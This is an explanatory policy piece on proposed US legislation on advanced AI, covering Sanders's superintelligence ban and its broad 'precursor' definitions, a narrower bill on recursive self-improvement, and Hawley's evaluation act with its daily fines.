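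Senator Bernie Sanders has unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. "It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down,'" he told Cappelletti (2026). Employees of several AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, called a ban a "profound mistake" that would sacrifice medical and scientific progress.

The bill's definitions are a more immediate problem than its goal. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill would also outlaw systems with any one of six "precursor" traits. One is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and Sanders and Casar themselves had announced that today's models can automate research. On that reading, the leading developers would be breaking the law as soon as the ban took effect, and people who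 acted recklessly could face criminal charges even if they did not intend to violate it. Supporters of a pause might want that result, but Congress should decide it openly and not through a broad definition.

In November 2026 Casar suggested a "skinny bill" covering only recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI. He thought it might attract Republican votes in the new Congress. Reason notes that the September bill uses the term once without defining it, so a narrower bill would first have to specify how much AI help a human researcher may use.

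Some Republicans also want mandatory rules. Senator Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would have the Energy Department test the most powerful systems and fine companies that don't comply at least $1 million a day. It has been in a Senate committee since September 2025. This bill and the Senate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models suggest that a legal power to stop a model has support in both parties, though they haven't agreed on who should hold that power or how soon a judge should be able to review its use.
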